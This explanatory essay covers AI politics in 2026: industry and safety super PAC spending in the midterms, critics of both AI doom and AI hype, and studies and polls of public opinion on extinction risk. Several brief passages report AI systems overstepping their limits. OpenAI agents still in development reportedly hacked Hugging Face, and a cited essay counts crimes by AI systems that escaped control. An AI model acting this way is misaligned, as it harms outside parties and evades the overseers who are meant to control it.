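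Think Big spent more than $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future. The attack still made sense because Democratic primary voters dislike ICE and mostly want stricter rules for AI, so a group that wants lighter rules would gain little by telling them so. Bores lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". But if voters rejected him over immigration, we can learn almost nothing from his defeat about their views on AI.

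Leading the Future had shown that it could hurt an opponent, but it lost the support of two donors as a result. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more. Both networks largely stayed out of the autumn campaign. The Intercept's analysis of official records, as reported by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

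### What the money bought

These are the results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report from just after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Notable success | Defeat of Alex Bores | Election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado |
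| Notable failure | Defeat of Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina | Defeat of Alex Bores |

Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, so its record of 41 wins out of 48 is less impressive than it looks beside ten out of 17. Suppose that 40 of its candidates ran in seats that their party wins 95 per cent of the time, and that the other eight each had a 40 per cent chance. Without any help, about 38 of the first group and three of the second would win, or 41 in total. WIRED found that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

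The Bores race is also weak evidence of what money can do. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him, but he lost. In South Carolina, committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Graham in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, and she lost too. She might have lost by more without the money, and Democrats were winning all over the country that night for reasons that had little to do with super PACs.

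Money probably mattered most in close primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates. Public First spent over $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, against a challenger from the left. The spending may have decided the race if her victory was narrow, as NDTV Profit reports. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, write that she "sailed" to victory, which would make that unlikely.

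A super PAC can also influence politicians who never appear in its advertisements. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, says that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks they now fear the voters more. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he then came out in favour of state regulation.

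Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that no AI law can pass the Senate without 60 votes. That requirement protects the industry from a strict federal law, but it also blocks the federal law that Leading the Future wants. State laws stay in force while Congress does nothing.

### Left and right on both sides

The split over AI doesn't follow party lines neatly. Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart run Public First, and Leading the Future also has one strategist from each party. In mid-September Sanders and Steve Bannon both attended the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting in Washington on making AI serve people. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah who wants the government to examine AI's nuclear risks. Leading the Future supported Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat from California who shares some of the public's worries but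 wants to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

In 2026, Trump and the Republican leadership in Congress defended the AI industry, while dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Many, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, talked about data centres. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, said after the election that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to.

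The extinction warning did appear in the campaign, but as an accusation against technology leaders. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction". The warning had a different use in the 2023 statement on extinction, where technology leaders' signatures served as evidence that the danger was real. Ossoff's listeners can agree that rich men are behaving badly without deciding whether AI will cause human extinction.

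Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was among the candidates who gained most from Leading the Future's money. He wants federal guardrails on AI and said it "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids."

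## Critics who reject both doom and utopia

When the Utah candidate Ben McAdams said that AI could cure cancer or destroy children, he assumed that AI will be extremely powerful. Most people who warn of extinction or promise abundance assume the same. Several critics reject this premise, for different reasons. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think both camps exaggerate what AI can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both misjudge how fast people will adopt it. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both camps to a single ideology. Any of these claims could be right while the others are wrong, since a very capable technology can spread slowly and an idea can be true even if its origins are objectionable.

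### "The AI Con"

Bender co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" and joined in its authors' response to the pause letter in 2023. *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and Hanna, opens with a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked researchers and executives for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) a ruse that keeps people worrying about imaginary machines while a few companies profit from other people's writing, data and labour. According to a net.wars review, also titled *The AI Con* (2025), they see doomers and "boosters", their name for people who promise utopia, as two sides of the same coin. Both stories make AI's makers look impressive, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful.

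They also object to the term "AI", which they call marketing. Companies use it for programs that recommend bail, sort photographs, suggest films, transcribe speech and write text. These programs have little in common, but the shared name makes a program that decides who gets welfare benefits seem more credible because chatbots are fluent. Bender and Hanna prefer to speak of "automation" and ask what a particular system automates. This is good advice because "AI" is too broad to test, while a court can check whether a particular bail program predicts who will turn up for trial.

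*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's book, describes people who were harmed because someone oversold a system. In 2017 the Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". In 2023 an American lawyer relied on court cases he had found through ChatGPT, some of which his opponents couldn't find. Bender and Hanna accept well-tested uses, such as spell-checkers and programs that show radiologists which part of a scan needs a closer look.

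Doom and hype both assume that AI will be powerful, but they recommend opposite things, so the claim that they are the same story is only partly right. The shared assumption may also be true, and pointing out that both sides hold it doesn't show otherwise.

*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, according to Eye magazine's review, and by 2026 there was much more evidence of what AI could do. The book says that companies sell as "AI" products supposedly able to do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity", and it lists machines that do science among the false promises. *AI #189*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, found with an average of three hours' computing on each. Some of the proofs may contain errors, but if even a few are sound, research mathematics is no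 longer something only people can do.

Whether the proofs are correct does not depend on whether the system understood them, though Bender and Hanna could answer, perhaps rightly, that it did not. In *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile reviewer also objects that Bender and Hanna look only at how a model learns to predict text and ignore reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, such as a program that runs. A model trained this way does more than imitate its sources.

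Some other sceptics have changed their minds. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), a writer who had considered GPT-4 a bad thinker admits getting "several critically important things wrong about AI". The essay gives as its reasons the summer's mathematical results and at least 20 crimes by AI systems that had escaped control. One writer's change of mind is weak evidence, but readers can check both reasons.

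### Who counts as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), examines the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher caused a political panic by repeating what Nick Bostrom and others had said for years. When Geoffrey Hinton defended Evan Hubinger's p(doom) on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames the assumption that the people who build a technology know best. He thinks society has let the industry "set the terms of debate", so he would challenge the framing rather than the probability estimates.

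He is right about expertise. An engineer who trains models knows a lot about how they behave in tests, but has no special knowledge of how armies, hospitals or governments would respond to an attack, and the chance of extinction also depends on that response.

Ball's subtitle, which calls the extinction warning "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", is less convincing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good told the story decades before there was an AI industry, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book. The companies also can't control how people use the story. In November 2026, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She deferred to the engineers about the danger, as Ball complains people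 do, but AI companies would be unlikely to choose a ban as the remedy.

### From a method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI is a con. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. They distinguish three things that popular accounts run together:

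- *Methods* are general techniques, such as large language models.
- *Applications* are products built on those techniques, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
- *Adoption* is the decision to use a product. Wider use may also require companies to reorganise, staff to retrain and legislators to change the law.

Methods can improve quickly, but the other two take longer. Electric generators ran for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt whole factories around production lines.

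Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new programs slowly.

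Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, although it helped with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Even if AI reduced those hours to zero, the same work would still take at least 96.5 per cent of the time, so output per hour would rise by at most about 3.6 per cent. Larger gains would require people to use AI for more of their work.

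The economic half of this argument still looked sound in 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson praises Narayanan and Kapoor in an essay that then asks what would follow if they were wrong. He observed that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, who had seemed easy to replace. He also quotes the researcher François Chollet, who says that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

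Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some points about what AI can do. In May 2026 Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code. But they also accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In August they published the essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which they describe in *At a glance* as early evidence from two case studies. They were wise to include "yet", because two cases can't settle the question and METR has found that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress.

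They also made a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it sounds. They discount an experiment in which an AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. By that standard, an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't prove them wrong.

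Their account works less well for danger than for prosperity. In 2025 they wrote that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, and that organisations would trust a system with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in small ones. But in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of a runaway agent. OpenAI agents that were still in development hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before any customer had adopted them.

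The name "normal technology" is also a problem, because a legislator who reads only the title could easily conclude that AI needs no attention, which is the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that "normal" doesn't mean "nothing to see here", and that he takes the dangers seriously enough to be glad people study them. Mounk replies that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal".

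### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever causes it. Non-proliferation means limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. One reason for their preference is that they think non-proliferation can't last. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but many organisations know how to build capable AI, and open-weight models are only months behind the best models.

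They also argue that a model often can't tell what it is helping with. A persuasive email, for example, could be for a sales campaign or a fraud. A filter that checks incoming mail for suspicious links has a better chance of catching the fraud. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, one flaw could affect everyone who depends on them.

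Several weaker defences can stop more attackers than one strong one. If controls on who gets a model stop 95 per cent of attackers, 5 per cent get through. If attackers instead face three later barriers that are independent and each stop 70 per cent, 2.7 per cent get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If somebody then leaks the model, the access controls stop nobody, but the later barriers still work.

But the same numbers also support using both. With all four barriers in place, only about 0.14 per cent of attackers would succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that restrictions also keep AI away from the people defending hospitals and power grids, which would weaken the later barriers. The barriers may not be independent either, because an AI clever enough to get past one may get past the others for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this case, and resilience would be of little help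 in it if nobody survived to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures they favour, such as open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone built one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a figure as poorly grounded as p(doom). They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor say research might likewise show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero. But astronomers didn't ignore the asteroid while they were finding out. The comparison is a good argument for funding research, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want, but it gives no reason to assume that the answer will be reassuring.

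The events of July 2026 support the case for resilience in one respect, because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, so the target's defences worked better than the developer's supervision. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have done little to build resilience, because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They also accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare, which is close to what Dario Amodei wants from pacing.

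### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, try to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task, in the first place. The acronym, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out, covers seven movements:

| Letters | Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. |
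| E | Extropianism | Life and intelligence should expand without limit, with as little interference from the state as possible. |
| S | Singularitarianism | Machines will soon surpass people, and we should work to make this go well. |
| C | Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through space and transform itself along the way. |
| R | Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better. The movement grew up online, largely around Yudkowsky. |
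| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good. |
| L | Longtermism | The far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. |

Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind the race for AGI grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They say that movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, and that companies talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for the harm they do.

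Part of the evidence is historical. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. The movements also share members such as Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later became a leading longtermist. These links help to explain why the extinction warning and the promise of abundance so often come from the same circles.

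The bundle nevertheless includes people who disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. Yudkowsky would support bombing data centres to stop what Sam Altman is building, and the founders of effective accelerationism chose its name to mock effective altruism. If the ideology leads some people to race to build superintelligence and others to campaign to ban it, then it doesn't explain why someone does one rather than the other. Globaia, a website that summarises the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views, and that the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves less reason to dismiss the people trying to stop the race.

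An idea's origins also can't show whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem on natural selection the effective accelerationists misuse, was a committed eugenicist. His mathematics is correct, and medical researchers still use his statistical methods every day. Such a history is a good reason to check an idea for old prejudices, such as the habit of ranking all minds on a single scale, but it isn't evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control.

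In 2026 the same kind of argument came from the opposite side. Mowshowitz, a supporter of the safety movement, complained in October that people trying to stop growing support for regulation were attacking safety groups for their links to effective altruism. By then Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had also taken up the cause, and neither fits the ideology that Gebru and Torres describe.

They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety protocols. This recommendation doesn't depend on the history. A hospital can use a few thousand chest X-rays to test a program that reads them, but nobody can test a system for every possible use. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this, since they object to superintelligence and not to systems built for narrow tasks.

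### Harms that don't depend on how clever AI is

Some of the critics' best points would hold even if the critics were wrong about everything else. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition program had wrongly matched his driving licence to a shoplifter on a security video. Bender and Hanna report that the program had searched 49 million photographs.

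A better program would still have been dangerous. If it wrongly matched only one innocent face in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would still match about 49 innocent people. If the thief's photograph wasn't in the database, every match would be wrong. The police therefore need other evidence before they arrest anyone, however accurate the program becomes. Williams is Black, as are most of the people known to have been harmed by such mistakes.

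Other harms occur because a system works well. Bender and Hanna describe apps that teenagers use to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nude pictures, and more realistic pictures would make the bullying worse. In TIME's profile of her, Gebru points to how companies use the image of a thinking machine to hide the labour of poorly paid workers, many of them in the global South. These workers' wages depend on their bargaining power, which better models do not increase.

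Who makes decisions about AI is also a separate question from how capable it is. A benefits office can use mediocre AI to turn people away without explanation, and the people who control a superintelligent AI would have far more power over everyone else. A sceptic and a believer can therefore both object to a few executives deciding what to build, and the sceptic's objection still holds when models improve.

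### Rules that both groups can support

Many people who warn of extinction reply that the same rules help against both kinds of harm. For several rules this is plainly true:

| Rule | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose test results and incidents. | Buyers learn which systems misidentify people. | Governments learn when agents escape. |
| Independent auditors examine systems. | They can find bias before a benefits office relies on a program. | They can find dangerous abilities before a company relies on a model. |
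| The law protects outside researchers and whistleblowers. | Staff can report the misuse of personal data. | Staff can report that managers ignored a warning. |

Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers among the measures that people on both sides of their own debate support.

Narayanan used to think that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. He has since said he was wrong, and experiments with news headlines support his new view. He also cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms and required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety tests with the government. He says the people focused on extinction and those focused on present harms benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

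In 2025, groups that warn of extinction and critics who focus on present harms campaigned on the same side. Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Future of Life Institute opposed it, as did the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on the power of technology companies and the harm they already do. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

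They had split a year earlier over SB 1047, a Californian bill by Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the debate brought together people who were sceptical of catastrophic risk. Some opponents were companies protecting their profits, but others were scholars who thought the state was restricting freedom because of a danger it hadn't shown to be real. The disagreement was partly about open models, which no developer could shut down after release.

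Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower one, also by Wiener, which mainly requires disclosure.

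## What the narratives do to public opinion

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether readers are distracted in this way. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American.

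### What five headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Each participant read five headlines about either AI as a threat to human existence, present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated whether AI would cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

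The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if all 69 were false, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four apparent successes by chance, so they also applied a stricter test that corrects for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Passes the stricter test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
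| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Present harms would be significant | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly fails |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

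These effects are small. A change of 0.28 would result if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point on the scale and the rest didn't move.

If the warnings distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one did, in the May experiment, and that fall didn't reappear in the larger June experiment, in which each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The other ratings of present harms rose slightly or hardly changed. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. This is a fair reading of the results, although they don't rule out a fall too small to detect.

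Their other conclusion, that people are much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, calls for more caution. Participants rated present harms as more likely, but deepfakes already exist, so a sensible person would rate them as more likely than extinction whichever they feared more. Participants also rated the impact of existential harm about the same as the impact of present harms, which is strange if they took the question literally. The ten-point scale may be part of the reason, since someone who gives mass unemployment an eight can rate the end of humanity only two points higher.

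### What one exposure cannot show

The experiments took place after the open letters of 2023, so the participants, including the control group, had probably heard the warning before. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines and can't show the effect of years of such headlines.

They also can't show what happens in newsrooms and legislatures, where space and hearing time are limited and attention to one risk can displace attention to another. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords raised this concern, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Testing for displacement would mean counting articles, hearings and research grants on each subject before and after the warnings became prominent. In University of Zurich's *Current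 AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a narrower claim than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### An evening with the argument

An hour of argument might change people's views more than five headlines would. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and objections for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

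The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The change depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

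Newcomers moved most, probably because people who have heard an argument many times have usually made up their minds about it. But the fall among experts comes from two people.

The study is weak evidence of persuasion. It had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and their average estimate at the start was already three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Some people may also have given a higher number out of politeness, although they replied anonymously. The final survey took place at the end of the evening, so it can't show whether any change in opinion lasted.

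Reading about AI safety seems to have little effect on specialists' level of concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read articles on the subject. They liked Stuart Russell's piece on alignment best. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

### Which messages make people want to act

People can accept a warning without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) investigated which messages about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact their representative. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025.

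The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four of the messages, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people call everything important. In a simple version of the scoring, a message that people picked as best in 35 per cent of its appearances and worst in 15 per cent would score +20, and one that they picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

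Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and those about extinction ranked last.

These scores are relative, so they don't show how many people any message would move to act. Even the top-scoring message could move almost no one. Focus groups gave reason to suspect this of the jobs messages, because participants cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

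Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. A badly written message could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way, and a better one might have raised it. The abstract calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

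Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate exponential growth, and that an AI takeover resembles nothing anyone has experienced. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for applying these ideas to AI. Their own ranking counts against the first explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and those messages did better. The third explanation fits the results best, because most people know work and childhood from experience.

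The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, so they have an interest in results that tell campaigners how to campaign. But they also believe in the extinction risk and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were not trying to show that such warnings fail with other people.

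### Few tests of optimism or acceleration

Researchers have studied the other two narratives much less. Hoes and Gilardi ran one of the few tests of an optimistic message by having a third group read about AI's benefits, but the main text of their paper gives no effect sizes for that group. Experiments on accelerationist messages are even rarer. A useful experiment would show some people Andreessen's claim that delay is a form of murder, show others the argument about China, and then ask both groups about regulation.

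The nearest evidence so far comes from polls that mention the race between countries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A CBS News/YouGov poll that week asked about the two subjects separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China but also wanted to slow AI down, though not stop it. The argument about China therefore seems to persuade many people that the race matters, but not that the country should hurry. However, a poll can't show whether hearing the argument changed anyone's mind.

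The promise of abundance lost ground while company leaders were making it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports yearly answers to a question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, took place from 22 to 28 June 2026. Most of the people missing from this table said they felt equally concerned and excited:

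| Year | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | More concerned, aged 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% |

Gallup instead asks whether AI does more harm than good, and its trend is less steady. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 40 per cent answered "more harm" in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Only 9 per cent said "more good", and most said equal amounts of both.

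People who reject the general promise of AI may still accept parts of it. CBS News found some optimism about medical discoveries, and more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder.

### How many people fear extinction?

YouGov has the longest series on extinction itself. It asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first survey, published in April 2023, covered 20,810 adults. The later figures come from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and MarketingProfs, a marketing site that reported YouGov's results. Where these sources give a sample size, it is between 1,100 and 2,000 people.

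| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Some texts published since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | (First reading, just after the pause letter) |
| November 2023 | 43% | The statement on extinction, Andreessen's manifesto |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | Altman's "The Intelligence Age", Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" |
| March 2025 | 37% | Vance's speech in Paris |
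| June 2025 | 43% | Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" |

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023. The share among conservatives was 44 per cent, almost unchanged from 45 per cent in 2023.

The word "concerned" makes these answers hard to interpret. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, points out that the word could refer to how likely people think extinction is or to how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent may be very concerned, as people are about a 1 per cent chance that a lump is cancer. Someone else may think extinction fairly likely but have stopped worrying because they think nothing can be done.

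Two American polls from September 2026 show how much wording matters. Between 13 and 15 September, Public First (the London research firm, not the super PAC) surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico and asked how big the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 37 per cent said that this would almost certainly happen (17 per cent) or saw a significant risk (20 per cent), and another 26 per cent saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

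A campaigner could therefore say that 17, 37, 63 or 73 per cent of Americans fear extinction, and cite a real poll each time. The 73 per cent figure is the highest partly because that poll's question is easy to agree with. It uses both "could" and "potentially", which each mean only that something might happen, and it refers to a threat to survival, which is less than extinction.

People also give answers that seem inconsistent. Android Central (2025) reported on an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both figures are right, at least one person in ten considered both outcomes likely. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI less intelligent than humans could still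 start a nuclear war, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn about superhuman AI. Some of these people had probably never thought about the question before.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

### Belief, worry, priority and action

An opinion about AI can be a belief about what will happen, a worry, a view of how much AI matters compared with other problems, or a reason to act. Public support for the extinction warning looks very different depending on which of these a pollster measures.

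The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) has the best data on how many voters believe AI threatens humanity but don't treat it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

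If 27 per cent of voters think extinction is likely and 25 per cent think so without making AI a priority, about 2 per cent do both. AI is therefore a priority for about 7 per cent of those who think extinction is likely (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but voters who think extinction is likely seem hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

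Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. People may also be quicker to tell a pollster that the danger is "likely" than to bet on it. Or they may believe the warning but doubt that any candidate can help.

Support for rules is much broader than either belief or priority, because people don't have to expect extinction to want safer products. The figures below include a British survey by Opinium, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*:

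| | Finding in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 27% of American voters think extinction by AI is likely. | The Argument |
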